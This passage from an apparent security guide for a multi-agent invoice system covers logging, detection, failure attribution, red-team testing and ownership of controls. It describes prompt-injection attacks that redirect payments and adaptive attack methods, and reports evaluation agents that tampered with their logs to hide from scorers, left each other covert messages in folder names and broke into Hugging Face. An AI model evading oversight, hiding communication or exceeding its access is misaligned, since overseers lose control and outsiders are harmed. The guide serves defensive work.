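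| T-481, step 4 | Step 3 | Records agent 3 | Its own write access | Coordinator's request: untrusted | Replaces the account ending 204 with one ending 771 |
| T-655, step 5 | T-655, step 4 | Payments agent 9 | Clerk's request to pay invoices, up to €2,000 | Account number from T-481, step 4: untrusted | Pays €1,900 to the account ending 771 |

The investigator can spot the change of account by reading two columns together. The records agent uses its write access every day, and most tasks in this system involve untrusted text. But in step 4, an outsider's text led the agent, on its own authority, to make a change that went beyond the clerk's request.

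The payment in the last row looks normal apart from the source of the account number. An investigator who starts with the missing €1,900 can follow that source back to e-mail 5531. Without the source field, only the supplier would link the two tasks. The investigator can also use this field to search for every other payment that used a value written during T-481.

### What to store, where and for how long

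The company needs to store the full text of messages and tool results, at least for a while, because a summary may omit the exact words of an injected instruction. If a model writes the summary, the instruction may also affect what it writes. Full text takes more space and contains more personal data than short summaries, which the company would otherwise prefer.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent logs are large and repetitive. A harness normally sends the model its whole context again at every step, so a log that copies the full input each time repeats most of its text. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, such a log will hold 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are distinct. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by a digest removes the repetition without losing anything.

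Invoices contain names, addresses and sometimes the bank details of people who trade under their own name. European data protection law requires a company to keep no more personal data than it needs, and to keep it no longer than necessary. A sensible compromise is to store the trace separately from the full text. Finance and security staff can search the trace, which holds identifiers, labels and decisions. The company encrypts the full text, lets only investigators open it, and deletes it sooner than the trace.

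How soon a company can delete its logs depends on how long an attack can stay hidden. Suppose an attacker uses an e-mail to change a supplier's account today. The supplier's next invoice arrives in 30 days, the company pays it 30 days after that, and the supplier complains after another 30. A company that deletes its logs after a month would have lost the e-mail two months before anyone looked for it. Keeping the full text for six months would cover this case with about three months to spare.

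The agents must not be able to change the records of what they do. OpenAI found this risk in its own systems after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report on the incident, models under evaluation sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide from the automated scorer how they had obtained an answer. None of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received.

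The invoice system's harness should send each record straight to a separate machine, using a credential that can add records but cannot edit or delete them. Each record can include a digest of the one before, so that the digests no longer match if a record is missing or altered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For payments, the policy engine should block the payment if it cannot store the record first.

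If the company asks a language model to search the logs for an attack, the model will read the attacker's instructions and may follow them. An agent that investigates incidents should therefore have no tools except search.

### Fixed rules

The map and the permission table already describe what should happen in the invoice system, so software can compare them with what does happen. The company could start with these alerts:

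- Two agents exchange data by a route that is not one of the nine channels on the map.
- A task that began with an invoice leads to a request to change supplier data.
- The policy engine refuses several calls from the same agent run.
- The bank, the mail server or the database records an action that is missing from the trace.
- A task takes many more steps than similar tasks usually do.

Comparing the trace with outside records is the only one of these checks that would catch an agent or tool taking actions that the harness doesn't see. For example, only the mail service would have recorded the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems for this reason.

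Fixed rules are inexpensive and easy to explain to an auditor, but someone has to think of each one. For example, a known supplier who adds €400 to a genuine invoice would break none of them.

### Graph-based detection

He et al. designed a system to detect attacks made up of harmless-looking steps. It draws a graph with a node for each agent and tool and an arrow for each message or call. It first maps the interactions that the design allows, then adds those that occur as the agents work. SentinelAgent, a separate monitoring agent, checks the graph at three levels: whether a node behaves according to its role, whether a message contains signs of injection, and whether a whole path matches a known attack pattern.

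A language model drafts the list of normal and suspicious paths from the agents' roles and permissions, and security staff correct it. He et al. decided against treating every unexpected path as an attack because they expected too many false alarms. When a path looks suspicious, the system checks each step again with a stricter threshold. If it finds nothing wrong with any step, it passes the case to a person.

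The SentinelAgent paper describes tests on an e-mail assistant, whose agents classified, summarised and answered messages, and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. SentinelAgent detected the attacks described in both systems. But the researchers wrote the e-mail traces themselves, and the paper reports neither a detection rate over many attacks nor a false alarm rate. These demonstrations therefore don't show how many attacks SentinelAgent would miss.

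The e-mail case also shows a limit of graphs. He and colleagues list a route from the classifier to the answering agent as normal, because the assistant is supposed to reply to some messages by itself. The hostile e-mail took the same route, but they describe that step as a deviation. The shape of the graph could not have distinguished the attack from a normal reply, so the checks on the message and on the recipient's address must have done so.

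The invoice system would have the same difficulty with a false invoice, because it takes the same route as a real one, from the mail agent to the payments agent. A graph is more useful for detecting the false notice, since processing an invoice should rarely involve writing to the supplier database. He and colleagues also acknowledge that SentinelAgent runs on a language model and can make mistakes or be misled by hostile text. Their threat model assumes that nobody has compromised it.

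A language model may not be the best tool for detecting abnormal runs. *MAADBench* (2026) compared detection methods for multi-agent systems by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal run higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Detectors built on language models scored about 0.57 to 0.63, while some methods that cost much less to run reached about 0.79 to 0.80. The language models were versions of Google's open Gemma, so a stronger model might do better, but it would cost more to run. *MAADBench* suggests calling a language model only for selected cases.

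### What false alarms cost

Suppose the company handles 200 invoices a day and each produces ten messages, or 2,000 messages a day. The boundary filters that Paul and Nandy tested wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of legitimate content. At that rate the company would get 2,000 × 0.023 = 46 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, one person would spend more than seven and a half hours a day on them.

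Real attacks would be hard to find among the alarms. If there were one attack in a month of 20 working days, even a filter that caught every attack would raise 920 false alarms for each true one. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a failure of multi-agent systems, and this company would have reached that point with five agents.

The company could require two different signs before it alerts anyone. If each sign appears in 2.3 per cent of legitimate messages, and the two are independent, both will appear in about 0.05 per cent, or roughly one message a day. More attacks would get through, because two independent signs that each appear in 90 per cent of attacks would appear together in only 81 per cent. The signs are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but honest invoice may well trigger both, so the company should first use its own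 records to measure how often both appear in legitimate messages.

The company can also save effort by considering consequences before alerting anyone. For example, nobody needs to look at a strange sentence in an e-mail if the structured handoff has already removed it. The software can record the sentence either way, and alert a person only if a request to change a bank account follows it.

### Finding the agent at fault

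Once the company knows that a task went wrong, it wants to know which agent to fix. Several agents may have made mistakes, and some of those mistakes may have had no effect on the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a definition to sort them out. Write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if a run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace what agent *i* did at step *t* with the correct action, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run *τ*<sup>(i,t)</sup>. The error was decisive if

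*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition blames the earliest.

Zhang and colleagues studied failures from 127 multi-agent systems. One was Magentic-One, and an algorithm generated the others. Three specialists labelled 184 failures with the agent and step responsible. The labelling took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before discussing them.

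They then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four published settings.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
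| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The study's headline accuracy figures, 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, come from different methods, and the figure for the step is barely better than chance. Results got worse as logs got longer, and on the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

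Less exact answers were more useful. On the Magentic-One logs, the model that read everything at once located the error to within five steps 43 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers for all those logs, each method also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use such a tool to decide which agent needs work or where a person should start reading, but shouldn't use it to decide who was responsible for one missing payment.

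Researchers have since improved both the data and the methods. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents a method that follows how an error spreads. It reported the best accuracy so far at finding the step that caused the failure in both parts of Zhang and colleagues' original data. Every method it compared was still markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent responsible.

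Better accuracy would not be enough to decide what to fix after an attack. In the false notice case, the company could have prevented the loss by correcting the mail agent's report, the coordinator's request or the records agent's change. Under the definition, the mail agent is at fault because its step came first, even though it accurately reported what the invoice contained. The most reliable fix was the approval rule for database changes, two steps later. Investigators should use the trace to list every point where a control could have stopped the attack, and then choose the control that is hardest to bypass.

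### The channel nobody had listed

In the attack on Hugging Face, the monitoring worked but the map of the channels between agents was incomplete. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be isolated, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages and began leaving each other notes there. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July.

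OpenAI's account shows that its staff and tools had noticed parts of this much earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
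| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its responders had found the board by 27 June, but even after the July outage, the leaders of detection and response did not know about it or why it mattered.

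Each alert described a technical event, such as a scan or an outage, that responders could deal with separately. An alert that isolated agents were communicating would have been harder to close. A rule to trigger such an alert needs a list of permitted channels and must cover any place where agents can leave information. When the agents built a new board on 8 July, they wrote their messages in folder names, which a monitor that read only file contents would have missed.

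The incident is also a good reason to have an alert for tasks that run unusually long. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to take part in the discussions on the board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. In the invoice system, the equivalent would be a coordinator that keeps looking for a way to pay an invoice that matches no order.

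OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the models often described their attempts at deception openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident.

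In a 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual traffic and contained it within an hour. OpenAI's monitoring tool had also raised an alert in time, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluation carried on. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. The invoice company could easily adopt the same rule for its payments agent, since few suppliers would notice a half-hour delay in payment.

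## Testing whether the controls hold

The company won't know whether staff can pause suspicious payments within half an hour, as the rule requires, until somebody sets off the alert on purpose. The structured handoff, the payment limits and the narrowed tokens also need deliberate testing, so the reviewers now have to attack the system themselves, starting with the threats they ranked earlier.

### Turning a threat into a test

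For each test, the testers need to define what the attacker controls at the start and what result the company wants to prevent, such as money reaching the wrong account. They also need to set how many tries they will make and how many failures they will accept, and they should do this before they see any results.

| Test | Starting point | Forbidden outcome | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A supplier's mailbox sends an invoice for €1,900 with hidden text that tries to make the mail agent report €4,900 | The mail agent reports €4,900, or the test bank pays it | The mail agent's error rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence; the bank never pays the false amount |
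| Tool limit | The tester replaces the payments agent's model and sends calls to the policy engine | An automatic payment exceeds €5,000, or the total exceeds €20,000 in any 24 hours | No such payment by any route the testers can find |
| Delegation | The clerk's task allows €2,000, and a tester who controls the coordinator requests three payments of €900 | The bank pays more than €2,000 for the task | The engine refuses the third payment, even if all three requests arrive at once |

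The message test has one pass rule for the model that reads the e-mail and another for the program that compares the amount with the purchase order. The company can tolerate an occasional mistake by the model if the program catches every false amount.

Testers should check the outcome in the records of the test bank and the supplier database, not rely on the agents' own reports. They should also run ordinary invoices through the system, including part-deliveries and credit notes, because a system that never paid anybody would pass all three tests.

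### Why the agents have to run together

Agents that pass their tests individually can still fail as a group. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, traces an attack in which outside text passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send e-mail. Each step looks valid by itself. In the first version of the invoice system, the mail agent would have passed a test of whether it reported accurately, and the records agent a test of whether it followed the coordinator's requests. Only a test of the whole path would have shown that a stranger could change a bank account.

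Some attacks split a harmful instruction into pieces that look harmless until a later agent combines them. Yang and colleagues describe a study that tested the pieces separately and then together, and showed that the combination caused the harm.

Testers can also make the reverse mistake of blaming the team for a weakness that one agent has on its own. They can check by repeating the attack on that agent alone, or with a channel removed. If the mail agent reports the wrong amount even when it works alone, changing the coordinator won't help. Yang and colleagues found that only six of 21 evaluations tried their attacks on a single agent, though all 21 could have.

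The test system should be a copy of the live one, with the same models, instructions, tools, permissions and policy rules. If the developers give the agents administrator rights to save time, the testers will find attacks that the live system blocks. If they leave out the payment tool, payment attacks will fail in the test even if they would succeed on the live system.

The test copy of the system should use invented data, dummy suppliers, a test bank account and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the company. No password or key from the copy should work on the live system. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from environments that were supposed to be isolated, so the testers should first check that nothing in the copy can reach the real bank.

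Some tests need to run several tasks in a row without resetting the database. A false account number saved in one task does no harm until a later task sends a payment to it, and a test that starts each task with a fresh database would miss this.

The company should also test recovery. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate it less directly than prevention. The testers can plant a false account number for a supplier, let several tasks use it, and give the response team only the trace. The team passes if it finds every affected payment and the supplier's next invoice is paid to the right account.

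### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the FIDES and Progent results, comes from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, spent several days correcting and extending AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the attacks its staff added, which instruct the agent to run a malicious program, copy large amounts of data or send personalised phishing e-mails. The agent frequently obeyed all three kinds of instruction.

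AgentDojo tests a single agent with tools, so it can help the company choose a model for the mail agent but cannot show whether text will get through to the payments agent. Several newer benchmarks test groups of agents. *TAMAS* (2025), which its developers believed was the first benchmark for multi-agent safety, found multi-agent systems highly vulnerable to many kinds of attack.

None of these benchmarks yet gives a figure that a company could apply to its own system. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security and found that 42 used a fixed set of agents. The other two let agents start new agents, but only under one administrator. Ten of the 44 used deception games or negotiations, which have little in common with business tasks such as paying invoices.

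"Attack success rate" can mean different things. Suppose testers send 100 hostile e-mails to a five-agent system, one per run, and exactly one agent obeys in 20 runs and none in the rest. The success rate is 20 per cent if they count runs, but 4 per cent if they count each agent in each run (20 out of 500). Thirteen of the audited works calculated a success rate, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing such figures unless the definitions match.

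A benchmark may still save the company some work. ACIARena, for example, has separate interfaces for the multi-agent system, the attacks, the defences and the evaluation, so a team could connect its own system and reuse the attacks. It would have to write its own pass criteria for the outcomes it forbids.

### Results for 2026 models

Developers now publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, using figures from that source and Schneier on Security's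 *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives a low failure rate for direct attacks but higher success rates for attacks through tools and external content. The rate for direct attacks is nearly irrelevant to an agent whose attackers plant instructions in the invoices it reads.

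By December, Gray Swan was publishing its results in a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's change log refers to version 2.0 of the prompt injection benchmark, so the new figures may not be comparable with those for Opus 5 in July.

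An agent's environment can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

VentureBeat reports that a tool that adapts its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of single attempts in coding, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. Differences between the tests could explain why this looks worse than the older model's perfect score. The company should look for the published test closest to each agent's work and then run its own.

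### Attackers who adapt

Most published defences did well against a fixed list of attacks, which cannot adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks specifically for 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

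Nasr and colleagues' attacks all work by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring the model's responses, selecting the best texts and using them to improve the next round. Software can do this with random changes, reinforcement learning or calculations on the model's internal values. People can also do it by hand, and more than 500 took part in an online competition for the study.

Two of the defences relied on how developers arranged the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of the input with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against both, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. In one successful attack, the text presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. The false notice in the invoice system uses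 a similar pretext.

These results do not mean that a fraudster would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The attackers also got feedback after each attempt, whereas the invoice system's mail agent never replies, so a stranger learns little from a failed e-mail.

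An outside attacker could practise elsewhere before attacking the system, and CAISI's hijacking test of January 2025 suggests that this works. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and keeping others aside for the test. On those unseen tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments.

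CAISI also found that an average could hide the most serious risks. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate was much higher for running a malicious program than for copying a user's files and demanding a ransom. The invoice company should therefore report a separate rate for each forbidden outcome, because a combined rate could hide a failure that drains the account among many harmless ones.

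Newer models have done much better, but attackers still get through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan explains that an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. The invoice company would lose the money either way, so it should also count successful attacks that the agent doesn't hide.

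CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model in the competition failed at least once. Attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with a limited budget should therefore develop attacks on a robust model and then try them on every model in the system.

The competition rate includes every clumsy attempt, so it can make a model look safer than it would be against an expert. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with selected strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, about nine times the competition rate. Results also depend on who does the testing. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition on AI hazards in general, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke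 any model.

Software can now do some of this testing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had a language model attack others in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier replies, while the defender started each round with an empty context. Success rates were 0 to 1 per cent in the first round but 7.9 to 16.8 per cent over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but they made three times as many attempts.

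OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red. It succeeded in 84 per cent of unfamiliar indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. It lowered the price of one item, listed an expensive new one for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

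OpenAI has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but a model may resist a familiar attacker better than a new one. The 20 per cent result on Gray Swan's benchmark is a reason for caution, although the two results aren't directly comparable because that benchmark measures indirect attacks and allows 15 attempts.

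### How many clean tries are enough

If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of *n* tries in a row without a success is

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the testers send 50 hostile e-mails and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5.8 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out only success rates above 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

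To show with 95 per cent confidence that attacks succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need at least 299 tries with no successful attack. This is the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is less than 0.05. If one attack succeeds, they need about 473 tries in total to support the same claim. They shouldn't keep adding tries until the result looks good, because that gives a weak system extra chances to pass.

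An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate is 4 per cent, 50 independent tries have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87). The table shows how much risk can remain when a test finds no successful attacks.

| Tries without a success | Highest true rate the result allows, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 50 new tries at that rate |
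|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, by the same calculation the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. This is consistent with a real improvement on the 3.7 per cent that The Space Lab reports without safeguards.

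Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. If each try against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 38 per cent of the time in ten tries and 99 per cent of the time in 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it repeated its five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate only from 57 to 80 per cent.

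This dependence can mislead the testers as well. Sending one e-mail 299 times shows how often that e-mail works, but gives little evidence about a different wording. The tries should vary in wording, language, file type and pretext, and people who have studied the defence should write some of them. Even then, the calculation applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Against Spotlighting, thousands of tries in which old attacks failed would not have predicted a success rate above 95 per cent with new ones.

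### Testing a limit in code

Testing a control enforced in code means looking for ways around it. The policy engine should refuse a request for €5,000.01 every time, so sending the same request 299 times adds almost no evidence. A single bypass fails the test because an attacker who finds it can use it again.

The testers should assume that the attacker has complete control of the model and can send any call the payments agent could. For the payment limits, they could try the following:

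- exactly €5,000, one cent more, a negative amount and an amount in another currency
- two payments sent at the same moment when the 24-hour allowance covers only one
- large payments just before and after midnight
- a payment while the policy engine or its log is unavailable
- a direct connection to the bank, using every credential the agents can reach

The simultaneous payment test is worth repeating because a timing fault may appear only occasionally. For the other cases, testers should spend their time looking for new routes because, as Yang and colleagues point out, blocking one step does not protect the system if an attacker can reach the same result another way. The system map is a good place to start.

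A pass on these tests is easier to interpret than a low attack success rate, though it does not prove that no bypass exists. A developer can read the engine's rules and check each one, and a better-written e-mail won't change how the engine compares two numbers. Models need statistical tests because nobody can inspect them this way. The combined defences that Paul and Nandy tested included both rule-based and model-based controls, so a single attack success rate could not distinguish a rare mistake by a model from a gap in the code.

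### Changes that reopen the review

A test result applies to the system as it was that day. Yang and colleagues warn that changes in membership, routing, delegation or shared state can invalidate the assumptions behind a defence. The company should reopen the review after any of these changes:

| Change | Example in the invoice system | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model setting | The mail agent moves to a newer model | Every attack in which that agent reads outside text, and its ordinary work |
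| New tool | The payments agent gets a currency converter | The tool's description and results, and every path it creates |
| New channel | The mail agent and records agent start sharing a folder | Text and data that pass through the folder, including between tasks |
| New permission | The automatic payment limit rises to €8,000 | The limit, the running totals and the largest possible loss |
| New outside agent | A supplier's agent starts negotiating with the mail agent | Attacks over several messages, and any data the mail agent could disclose |

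A change of model needs new tests even if the new version scores better. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but did less well against new attacks written for it. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the version. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks over several turns succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. Cisco tested conversations with models, not agents with tools, but the difference is large enough to justify repeating the tests when such a setting changes, as for a new model.

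When the system changes, reviewers can update the map, find the paths the change affects and repeat the tests on those paths instead of restarting the whole review. They should keep every attack that has ever succeeded and run it again, then allow time to try new ones.

The company won't notice every change. A supplier can connect an agent to its own mailbox without telling anyone, and a vendor may update a model without changing the model's name. So the reviewers should also repeat the main tests on a fixed schedule. New versions of MCP are due every six months and would be a convenient reminder.

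## Assigning responsibility for security and monitoring

Repeating the tests on a schedule works only if somebody is responsible for it, and responsibility tends to be weakest between teams. Suppose three teams built the invoice system: the IT department made the mail agent, the data team the records agent, and the finance systems team the other three agents. A few months later, suppliers complain that the company mishandles their credit notes, so the IT department adds a free-text "remarks" field to the mail agent's messages and updates the software that checks them. The mail agent still passes its tests because it fills in the new field correctly. But the coordinator's model now reads sentences written by strangers, which the company had introduced the four checked fields to prevent.

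Every agent had an owner, but no team owned the format of the message between two of them. Most of this gap closes if the team that builds the receiving agent owns the channel. That team knows what its agent could do with a bad message, so the sending team has to ask it before changing the format. Under this rule, the finance systems team would also own the channel through the supplier database, even though the data team runs the database.

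### Six roles

An attack path can cross several channels, so owners for each channel are not enough. The company also needs people who look after the whole system, the equipment that all the agents share and the money at risk. Most companies will have some version of these roles:

- **Agent teams** build the agents, write their standing instructions and test them.
- **The platform team** runs what the agents share: their identities, the policy engine, the logs and the gateway, which is the software that carries their calls to tools.
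- **The security team** looks for attacks across the whole system and investigates suspected ones.
- **Operations staff** are on call day and night and respond first when an alert goes off.
- **The business owner** is the manager whose work the agents do and who accepts the remaining risk. In the invoice system, this is the finance director.
- **Vendors** supply the models and tools.

A vendor can promise to fix faults and report incidents, but the company is still responsible for choosing to use the product. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, recommends settling security, performance and data protection in the contract. It also suggests asking vendors for a separate identity token for each agent and a log of tool calls. If a vendor can't provide these, the company should look for another product or restrict the agent's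 access. The invoice company should also ask for notice before a vendor changes a model, because any change requires new tests.

In a small company, one person can fill several roles as long as nobody approves their own request for more access and someone other than the builder tests each agent.

### One accountable person for each job

The accountable person answers for whether a job gets done and settles disagreements about it, though other people may do most of the work. The company should write the names of a person and a deputy beside each role in the table.

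| Job | Accountable | Who else takes part | What the accountable person should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Head of security | All three agent teams | A map that matches the running system, with the date of the last test on each path |
| Format of each channel | Lead of the team that builds the receiving agent | The sending team; the platform team enforces the format | Their approval of every change to the format |
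| Tool approval | Head of security | The team that wants the tool; the vendor | A reviewed list that matches the installed tools |
| Permission changes | Finance director | The platform team makes the change; the security team can object | The reason for each increase and the new largest possible loss |
| Log quality | Head of the platform team | All agent teams | A recent payment traced from the bank back to the e-mail |
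| Alerts | Operations manager | The security team writes the rules | The time from each alert to a decision |
| Emergency shutdown | Operations manager | The platform team; the finance director approves the restart | The date and duration of the last drill |
| Notification of outsiders | Finance director | The security team supplies the facts; lawyers advise | A contact list with numbers that somebody has recently tried |

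It is debatable which team should own the record of what agents did. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests giving it to security operations and making the platform team responsible for enforcing rules as the agents work. One advantage is that investigators are the first to notice missing fields. The invoice company gives the record to the platform team because only that team can repair the logs. Either choice is better than shared ownership, which could lead each team to assume that the other had checked the record.

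The finance director has a conflict of interest over permissions, because higher limits make her department's work easier. If she raises the 24-hour payment limit from €20,000 to €30,000, the largest automatic loss over two days rises from €40,000 to €60,000. Having to explain that loss gives her a reason to be careful, but she may still underestimate the chance of an attack. The security team should therefore be able to raise objections with the chief executive.

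Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, requires a manager to renew an agent's authority regularly. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a new credential to the payroll agent before each monthly run, so a forgotten permission can't stay in force for years. The credential sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and separate hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology and describes the design without giving results, so the case illustrates how to assign responsibility but isn't evidence that the control works.

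The on-call staff need advance permission to shut down the payments agent in an emergency without first finding the finance director. A mistaken shutdown would delay some payments, but waiting for her could lose the company the rest of the day's payment limit. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal argues that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch" (MeriTalk, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine adds that a switch isn't enough unless somebody has tested the whole shutdown procedure.

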